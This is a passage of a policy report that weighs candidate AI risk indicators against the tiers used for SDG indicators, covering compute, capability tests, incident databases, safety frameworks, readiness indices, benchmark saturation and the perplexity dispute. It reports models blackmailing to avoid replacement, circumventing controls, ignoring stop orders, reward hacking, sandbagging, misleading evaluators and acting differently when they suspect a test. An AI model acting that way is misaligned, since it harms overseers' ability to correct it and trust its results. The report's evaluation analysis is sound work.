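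METR measures public models when it has the staff, and an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. It warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record. At one point in 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7. Its pre-release assessments use other tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, so the result is not a point on the time-horizon chart.

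### Dangerous biological and cyber abilities

Evaluators also test whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, they count the challenges a model solves or the steps it completes in an attack on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), based on more than 30 frontier systems, found that models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

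*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, summarises the published tests of AI models attacking whole systems. With explicit instructions and network access, frontier models carried out multistep attacks by themselves on simulated networks that had no active defenders. In tests that OpenAI published in July, its models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target.

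Epoch AI used another unit, the cost of an attack. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, had built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A minister could easily understand a series of such costs, which would probably be more useful than the percentage of challenges a model solves. But the cost depends on the target, so evaluators would have to choose comparable software every year.

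Biological tests are further from the harm they are meant to predict. Götting and colleagues (2025), for example, built the Virology Capabilities Test from 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. These scores do not show whether a novice could grow a virus with the model's help. A trial with novices in a real laboratory would be better evidence, but it would cost far more and raise safety problems.

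These results don't form a single series. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, choose the tasks and decide what to publish, while government institutes keep some methods secret for good reasons. Outside evaluators may also be unable to show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different ability, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot repeat the reasoning. SDG metadata rules would not allow an indicator whose calculation nobody else could follow.

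### Deceptive and rule-breaking behaviour

Behavioural tests measure what a model does when it has a reason to lie, cheat or exceed its permissions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave each model an invented company's email account, with messages revealing that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

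Claude Opus 4's 96 per cent blackmail rate comes from a scenario that researchers designed to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, so it isn't the chance that the model would blackmail an ordinary user. The result depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. If a model breaks a rule in 30 of 1,000 scenarios, its rate is 3 per cent. Adding another 1,000 in which the rules never get in the way of the task lowers the rate to 1.5 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. The rate can also fall if the model recognises that it is being tested.

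Evaluators also have to decide what counts as breaking a rule. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models under test had affected real systems outside the test environment. OpenAI's model had circumvented controls, whereas Anthropic's staff had misconfigured the environment in a way that allowed access to outside systems. A count of models that affected systems outside the test environment would include both cases, but a count of models that defeated a safeguard would include only OpenAI's.

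The World Internet Conference reports that, in simulated operating systems and databases, some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop, but it does not offer a common rate for 2026. METR checks its time-horizon runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide how to rescore them. If METR published the share of runs it rescored for each model, governments would have a modest but regular measure of cheating on ordinary work.

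### Incidents

Incident databases record harm that has happened, or nearly happened, outside the laboratory. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to classify news reports and group those about the same event. It recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 380 in 2025 to at least 575 in 2026. The totals include hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, so they don't show how many people were hurt. They also combine minor and serious events.

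The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has a much smaller count than the OECD's because its editors review reports before accepting them as incidents. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, and the OECD's figure for that year is nearly 12 times as high. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify the database's records by type of risk and severity. A count of serious incidents needs this kind of classification, but the tracker can only classify incidents the database has already accepted.

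The three projects begin with public reports, mostly in the press. They miss a fraud that a bank settles quietly, while a faulty chatbot at a well-known company may be reported in dozens of countries. Registers also miss some maternal deaths, but WHO's statisticians have studies that show roughly how many. The OECD monitor has no such correction. The World Internet Conference warns that reporting biases and changes in collection methods affect the totals, and that a rise in records is not the same as a rise in incidents.

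The counts also lack a denominator. If incidents rise by half while the use of AI doubles, incidents per use have fallen by a quarter. The maternal mortality ratio divides deaths by live births, but the right divisor for an incident count is less clear, because a hospital's diagnostic system and a teenager's chatbot are not comparable units. The share of incidents that involve physical harm needs no outside denominator, so governments could still learn something from it, provided that newspapers do not change which kinds of incident they cover.

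Legally required company reports would be better evidence than press coverage, but the reporting requirements are new and differ between jurisdictions.

### Developers' safety frameworks

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

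These marks are low on a scale that compares a young industry with industries that have managed risk for decades, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

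The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them. They assessed documents rather than practice, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scores also depend on whether a commitment exists, not on its quality. Other organisations use other scales. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators and covers more than frameworks, so its scores can't be compared with these.

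Scoring companies' frameworks repeatedly could show when a company weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments less specific without a clear justification. But their figures come from one round of scoring of the 2025 frameworks, so they can't establish a trend.

### National readiness

Readiness is the most familiar kind of measure to a statistical office because it is assessed by country and most of the evidence is public. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help countries apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO works with each government on questions about law, society, the economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. Dozens of countries have used the methodology. It produces a report with recommendations, not a score, and focuses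 much more on general ethical governance than on frontier models.

The AGILE Index on Global AI Safety Readiness, which Zeng Yi and colleagues in Beijing published in 2025, is narrower, concentrating on safety. It assesses 40 countries without requiring their governments to take part. This lets it cover more countries quickly, but governments have no formal opportunity to correct it.

Zeng Yi also co-led the World Internet Conference's readiness framework of November 2026. It covers 24 countries and has six dimensions, 22 secondary indicators and 130 tertiary ones. Each tertiary indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute. Rules convert the answers into a tier from S, the highest, to D. This tier rates a country's readiness on one indicator, whereas an SDG tier rates the indicator itself.

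For laws and policies, for example, a country needs at least one dedicated law or rule to reach Tier B. For Tier A, it must also have investigated or taken a decision on a particular AI product. Tier S requires comprehensive legal obligations, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical principles and at least one decision, such as a penalty, against a product. A country with excellent laws and no offenders therefore could not reach Tier S. The requirement is understandable, since unused laws are common, but a government could raise its tier by penalising a product.

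About two-thirds of the countries have relatively stable arrangements (Tier S or A) for setting standards. Only about a quarter have them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how AI systems are deployed. The results deliberately omit total scores and rankings. They also come with a warning that "No" means only that no evidence was found in the listed sources, so a government that publishes little will look less prepared than it is.

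The sample covers 24 countries, about an eighth of UN member states, which is too few for the SDG coverage rule. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The World Internet Conference says the sample serves the purposes of its own analysis.

### The OECD's capability scales

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, are the closest governments have come to a common scale for AI itself. They compare AI with human ability in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each area has five levels, with level 5 equivalent to human performance. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years, and they placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area.

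A level is easier to explain to a parliament than a benchmark score, and it stays meaningful when developers retire a benchmark, because experts can place systems on the same scale using new evidence. But five levels are coarse. If task length had doubled every 3.6 months since late 2024, it would have grown about a hundredfold in two years, and a system could have made most of that gain without moving up a level. Expert panels are also slow, and ratings of 2024 systems are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

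The OECD called this first version of its indicators a beta and did not design it to measure risk. None of the nine scales covers deception or help with weapons. The indicators are not one of the eight candidates, but they are a useful precedent because the OECD can bring governments together to agree a scale, which METR and Epoch AI cannot do.

### A provisional tier for each candidate

The table applies the SDG questions in order. The answers and tiers are this reference's own judgement. The SDG rule about countries doesn't fit measures of models or developers, so for those, "wide" data means data on most of the leading models or developers.

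| Candidate | Is the concept clear? | Is there an internationally agreed method? | Are data regular and wide? | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | Yes | No | Partly | III | Outsiders estimate most figures, each by their own method |
| Installed AI capacity by country | Yes, if counted by location | No | Mostly | III | Good estimates, but from a private research group |
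| Length of task an agent can complete | Yes, for software tasks | No | Partly | III | One non-profit sets the method and chooses the models |
| Dangerous biological and cyber abilities | Partly | No | No | III | Evaluators use different tests and withhold some details |
| Deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour | No | No | No | III | Evaluators differ on what to count and in which scenarios |
| Serious AI incidents | Partly | Partly | Regular, but mostly from the press | III | Definitions exist, but counts depend on news coverage |
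| Quality of safety frameworks | Partly | No | No, one round for 12 developers | III | Rival scales, and scorers must use judgement |
| National readiness | Partly | UNESCO's only | No | II for UNESCO's method, III for the others | Governments use UNESCO's method, but not for regular data |

Two of these decisions were close. The OECD has published definitions of an AI incident and, in February 2025, a common reporting framework. On a generous reading, these could count as an international method, which would put incidents in Tier II. But the monitor's figures come from news articles, not from reports made under the framework, so the available data weren't collected using the agreed method.

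The UNESCO method is in Tier II because UNESCO's member states asked for it and many have taken part in using it. It could probably meet the IAEG-SDGs' requirements for leaving Tier III, such as national involvement and tests in at least five countries. A stricter judge would object that a method that produces a narrative report is not yet an indicator. The method's breadth also helped UNESCO succeed, since governments found it easier to agree on questions about AI ethics than they would on a measure of dangerous abilities.

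### Where the data are

Seven of the eight candidates fail at the second question and so would fall in Tier III. The IAEG-SDGs had 38 per cent of its indicators in that tier in late 2016, so AI would begin from a much weaker position. Several candidates already have better data than many SDG indicators in Tier II, but they lack an agreement between governments. If an international body adopted a definition of installed capacity and a way of counting it, that indicator could move out of Tier III quickly.

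The measures with the most regular data are mostly the furthest from the harms. Computing power is easy to track because chips are physical goods made by a few companies, and METR can test a public model without asking anyone's permission. But a data centre may run only weather forecasts or drug research, so computing capacity is at best a sign of where risk could arise. Tests for dangerous abilities and deception are much closer to what governments fear, but their results are the hardest to compare.

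Incident counts are the exception. Of the eight indicators, they are the closest to actual harm, and they have thousands of records and several years of data. But they include only incidents that somebody wrote about, and reporters cover frauds and fake videos far more reliably than near misses inside companies. For the rarest and worst risks, a low count would not be reassuring, because the first serious case might also be the catastrophe.

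A scheme that admitted only indicators with good data, as the 2025 SDG review did, would therefore begin with computing power. Such a scheme might still be worth having, as long as nobody assumed that a fall in that indicator meant a fall in risk.

The eight candidates also leave gaps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorted its findings into seven domains, including the economy, human rights, and child safety and personal autonomy. Incident databases record some of the harm in these areas when a newspaper reports it, but none of the eight candidates was built to track slow changes such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot.

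## Can an AI measure that has matured stop working?

An SDG indicator drops out of Tier I when too few countries report, but the IAEG-SDGs had no comparable routine for when an approved method came into doubt. This gap is tolerable for most official statistics. A maternal death in 2030 will be the same kind of event as one in 2015, so a sound method for counting them stays sound. AI changes much faster, so a measure could keep its agreed method and its data on every leading model while its results became less meaningful each year.

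In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed six problems with measuring AI. Four of them can spoil a measure that used to work: tests become too easy, models memorise the answers, models recognise when they are being tested, and agents that carry out long tasks replace the chatbots the tests were designed for. The other two make the damage harder to detect. Developers control most of the safety testing of their own models, and some models mislead their evaluators.

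### Tests that become too easy

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, and a specialist typically needs hours to solve one. According to the Panel, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was 94 per cent by September 2026.

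That rise took 20 months. The SDG indicator on migration policies took 33 months to get from its first consultation to Tier II. If governments had begun work on a FrontierMath indicator in January 2025 and moved at the same speed, they would have approved it in October 2027, more than a year after the best models had solved nearly all the problems.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The benchmark currently has 338 problems, 295 of them in the easier part, so the hardest part has about 43 and the model missed roughly one. A better model could solve only about one more.

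A benchmark can also saturate below 100 per cent. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9 per cent in 2020 to 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

FrontierMath had a worse problem with errors. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released in June, addressed errors in 42 per cent. If a third of the official answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67 per cent before the correction and 100 per cent after it. The scores of 19 and 94 per cent come from before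 and after this revision, so part of the rise may be due to corrected answers. Treating the two as one series would require rescoring the older models.

Saturation does less harm when a government only wants to know whether models have crossed a threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, so it can do those tasks. But the benchmark cannot show whether the next model is slightly more dangerous or ten times as dangerous, and a regular indicator is meant to measure such differences.

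### Answers that leak

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can work out half of them. If 20 of the questions were in its training data with their answers, it can recite those 20. It would have got about ten of them right anyway, so it scores about 60 instead of 50. This is called contamination, and evaluators cannot detect it from the score alone.

Benchmark creators usually protect their tests by keeping the problems secret. Epoch AI published only ten of the original 300 problems in the easier part of FrontierMath and kept the other 290 private, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of it. Outsiders cannot tell from the results whether OpenAI trained its models on the problems, though its access is not evidence that it did.

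Keeping test questions secret may not be enough to protect a benchmark. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models do better on widely used benchmarks when the words in the test resemble the words in their training text. A model can therefore score higher because the material is familiar, even if it has never seen the questions.

Secrecy also conflicts with the openness that earns official statistics trust. A custodian that published a benchmark as openly as WHO publishes its maternal mortality data would ruin it, because the answers would probably end up in developers' next training data.

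### Models that recognise the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal states for signs that the model treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

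Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 per cent of situations it believes are real and in 1 per cent of those it believes are tests. If it suspects that half of the evaluators' scenarios are tests, they will measure a rate of 10.5 per cent. If a later version suspects 96 per cent, they will measure about 1.8 per cent. The chart would show a large improvement although the model behaved no better with real users.

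Test awareness can distort measures of ability too. The Panel warns that models could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people instructed them to or by their own choice. A low score would then falsely reassure governments.

### When agents replace chatbots

Evaluators used to give a chatbot a question and mark its answer. An agent works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again, so the score now depends on both the model and the harness.

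GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard harness that evaluators use for every provider, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own harness (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Both figures are correct. The lower one is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one is closer to what a determined user could achieve, which is usually more relevant to risk.

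First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found a similar gap in October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of its ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. An indicator that recorded models alone in one year and the best available harness in the next would show progress that came partly from higher spending. To avoid this, its metadata would have to fix the harness and the spending limit, and someone would have to decide when those had become unrealistic.

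### The Panel's three responses

The Panel's first response is to keep renewing the tests and to have systems carry out tasks in a working environment instead of answering a fixed quiz. First Proof uses new problems in each round. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Their answers could not leak because there were none, and software can check a proof. But each problem is useful only until someone solves it.

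Tests become harder to renew as models improve. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a summary of the group's work, Burnham argues that designers now have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who still outperform the AI. Giving up any of these makes a test more expensive or more open to dispute, and would make it harder for governments to agree on.

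Each renewal also interrupts the trend, as a revised definition does for an SDG indicator. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one attempt to fix this. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers at the same time. If the same model scores 80 per cent on an old benchmark and 30 per cent on a new one, the method rates the new one as harder and can place later models on the same scale, even if they were never tested on the old one.

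An index of this kind is probably the best available way to keep a long series going, but a single number can't show differences between skills. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index, while Claude led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. The index is also calculated from benchmarks, so leaked answers to them would raise a model's index score too.

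The second response is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers can read the model's written reasoning, or train a classifier on its internal activity to predict, for example, whether it is being honest. These methods could expose a model that behaves well only because its input looks like a test. But the written reasoning has to be accurate, and the classifier needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of a closed model have only if its developer agrees.

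The third response is to measure systems after release, through usage patterns, incident reports and users' accounts. Because these situations are real, there is no test for a system to recognise, and no test answers can leak. But developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and they cannot see how people use models they have downloaded. The data also becomes available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

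### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a headline measure that avoids some of these problems because it does not rely on exam questions. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The calculation uses the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

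loss = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n

perplexity = 2^loss

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The logarithms, without their minus signs, are 1, 2, 3 and 2. Their average is 2, so the loss is 2 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a perplexity of about 2.4. Lower is better.

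Developers calculate perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that later methods mainly harness it. He published the company's own scores on 22 November, although they help its competitors. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would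 happen to a company that broke it.

There is a serious case for perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, opposes relying on perplexity alone but accepts that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers it a much better measure than computing power because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains in pretraining that a count of chips misses.

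Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

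| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he also objected that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able. The worked example shows how easily this could happen. If the first model had given the third token a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, that token alone would have raised its perplexity from 4 to about 13.5. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of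 a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

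Ivanov tested how much a limit on perplexity would miss, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the leading open models overall. If the same held for the most advanced closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. That supports Kaplan's claim that loss misses a lot, though halving the speed of progress would still matter.

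OpenAI's figures show how little perplexity can change over time. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite coming almost three years apart. Yet the best result on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, rose from 36 to about 95 per cent between 2023 and 2026. A government that watched only perplexity would have thought little was happening for most of that time.

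Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because their models may divide text into tokens differently. If one model divides a passage into four tokens and another divides it into two, and both have a total loss of 8 bits, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 16, although they predicted the passage equally well. Developers also use their own texts and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves but not their heights. This suggests that perplexity would belong in Tier III under the SDG criteria, though no one has classified it that way. Measuring loss per character on a common text would solve the comparison problem fairly easily, but the measure would still not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

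Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. This covers more of the risk, but a capability index needs fresh benchmarks, and a test of evasion can fail if the model recognises it. Perplexity is useful as one published series among several, but Kaplan's argument against using it as the only limit is stronger. His objections would matter much less if no rule depended on perplexity, since companies would then have little reason to distort it.

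### Measures that age more slowly

Counts of physical things avoid most of these problems. A count of AI chips has no maximum score and no answers to memorise, and counting chips does not change how they behave. Statisticians would need to adjust for faster chips, but they already make similar adjustments for other goods.

Like training compute, though, a chip count misses gains in efficiency. Kaplan's post suggests that this matters in practice, because outsiders had greatly overestimated the compute used to train most of the Claude models released in 2026.

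Incident counts also have no ceiling and record events in the real world, but they are still vulnerable to the change from chatbots to agents. A chatbot giving one person dangerous advice is one incident, but if 1,000 copies of an agent make the same mistake in 1,000 companies on the same day, a database might record one incident or 1,000, depending on a rule its editors wrote before such agents existed.

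## Who could be custodian of an AI risk indicator, and who would supply the data?

An AI risk indicator needs an organisation that will maintain it for years, even if the indicator only counts chips. WHO could become custodian of the maternal mortality indicator because governments already sent it their death records. No international body receives AI data in the same way. The UN's scientific panel is the obvious candidate because governments created it to assess AI every year, but its mandate makes it better suited to using indicators than producing them.

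### The Scientific Panel's mandate

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members write one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. They must synthesise and analyse existing research in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Military uses of AI are outside their remit. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest and cannot be UN employees. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups, next held in New York in May 2027.

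Unlike an SDG custodian, the Panel has no mandate to collect data from governments, let alone companies. It synthesises existing research, so someone else must already have produced any figure it reports. It also could not make a method official, because it does not set rules or enforce standards, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

The arrangements that protect the Panel's independence would cause problems if it became a custodian. WHO consults governments on its estimates before publication, whereas the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the Panel, but richer countries fervently opposed it. The resulting independence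 suits a scientific assessment, but a government that thought the Panel had its national figure wrong would have no procedure for objecting. Statistical offices were in roughly the same position in the early SDG disputes.

The Panel's future is also uncertain. The General Assembly may reconsider its terms in a 2027 review, and the Panel's secretariat must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. This makes the Panel a weak basis for an indicator series that should run for a decade or more.

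The Panel could still publish the same set of other organisations' indicators every year. Its July 2026 report already included a chart of the best scores on three benchmarks, drawn from Epoch AI's data. The resolution also encourages UN agencies to research, map and report on progress in AI capacity-building. An agency such as UNESCO could reasonably cite that passage to support a readiness indicator, but the passage gives little support for a measure of what frontier models can do.

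### Four ways to divide the work

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University, formerly research lead for the UN's advisory body on AI, wrote *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* for The Global Observatory. She distinguishes data collection from analysis and describes four arrangements that international bodies already use in other fields.

| Arrangement | Who collects | Who analyses | Precedent | Weakness |
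|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global assessment | UN | UN | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Can miss local conditions |
| UN assessment of each country | UN | UN | Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which rates hunger on five levels | Expensive, and needs coordination with many national bodies |
| National self-assessment | Countries | Countries, then the UN combines the results | Reports to WHO on epidemic risk | Quality varies, and reports can be late or incomplete |
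| Open data hub | UN | Countries | World Bank's Climate Change Knowledge Portal | None given |

The open data hub also has a weakness that Fournier-Tombs does not mention. It helps only countries with people who can analyse the data, and few countries have such people for frontier models. The IPCC is also an awkward precedent for collecting data, because its scientists assess research that others have published. Its assessment cycles take six or seven years, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers. The Panel reports every year, but its reports get less review.

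SDG custodians combine several of these arrangements. When a country sends WHO its own death records, this resembles national self-assessment. When WHO estimates a ratio for a country without data, WHO is doing the assessment. The global SDG database is an open data hub. This comparison is an inference, not part of Fournier-Tombs's argument, but it suggests that AI risk indicators could also combine arrangements.

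Similarly, Fournier-Tombs expects the Panel to begin with a global assessment and advises it to add country assessments and self-assessments over time, keeping its measures comparable from year to year. She suggests that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory could expand to carry out the country assessments on the Panel's behalf, monitoring as many countries as possible on a defined set of metrics and publishing the results. New national AI bodies, such as safety institutes or ministries, would do the self-assessments.

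An observatory with a fixed set of metrics would be close to a custodian and is probably the most practical part of the proposal. Self-assessment is less promising for now. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so many may have nobody to complete the assessment.

Fournier-Tombs also assumes that a country that uses little AI has little AI risk. That is true for a faulty recruitment system, which harms only the people whose applications it screens, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease can start abroad. The Panel considers developing countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to cope with it. A country assessment would therefore have to cover exposure to AI used abroad as well as AI used in the country.

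### Six candidates

The table compares six possible custodians on what the job would require. The judgements are this report's own. "Access" means access to non-public data.

| Candidate | Mandate | Membership | Technical skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Strong for company reporting and incidents | Mostly high-income countries, without China | Strong in statistics, limited in testing models | Answers that companies volunteer | Answers to member governments |
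| UNESCO | Strong for ethics and readiness | Nearly universal, but the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave | Strong in education statistics and policy | Through governments | Governments help assess themselves |
| ITU, the UN telecommunications agency | Digital networks and standards, with AI at the edge | Nearly universal | Strong in telecommunications statistics | Through governments and member companies | Governments decide, and companies take part |
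| ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies | Can set methods but does not collect data | National standards bodies, including China's | Strong in writing standards | None | Industry experts help write the standards |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Shared evaluation methods, no duty to publish a series | Ten governments and blocs, without China | Strongest of the public bodies | Some members test models before release | Depends on developers' cooperation |
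| Epoch AI and METR | None from governments | None | Very strong | What developers allow | Free of governments, but dependent on funders and developers |

The OECD has come furthest in collecting AI risk data, but running a database is a smaller commitment than being a custodian, which has to stand behind its figures as WHO does with its maternal mortality estimates. An August 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), covers OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team that monitored catastrophic risks and give its work to other groups. The decision may well matter for safety, but it is a company reorganisation that software classified as an incident or hazard. Software also wrote the summary, and the page warns readers not to present its contents as the OECD's official view.

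The OECD would also have to explain its totals. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* summarises a speech in which Cormann gave a monthly average of 324 incidents and hazards for 2025, but the monitor's total for the year works out at about 380 a month. Later additions or a different counting period could explain the gap, and SDG metadata exist to settle this kind of question. The OECD also plans to publish live data on AI computing capacity, which would make it a natural custodian for that indicator.

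Three of the candidates are already custodians of SDG indicators: ITU for internet use, UNESCO's statistics institute for learning levels, and the OECD for aid. They have experience chasing governments for data and dealing with ministries that dislike the results. But Oweke warns that UN bodies compete for AI mandates as donor money shrinks, and lobby governments to strengthen their position against one another. If ITU and UNESCO both wanted the readiness indicator, a country might receive two questionnaires, while an indicator of deceptive behaviour could end up without a custodian, like the orphaned SDG indicators.

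ISO and IEC could set the method for an indicator, but someone else would have to collect the data. If their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, published a standard for counting chips or describing a test, that would amount to international agreement on the method. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, whereas anyone can read an SDG indicator's metadata for free, so governments would probably want these standards to be free too.

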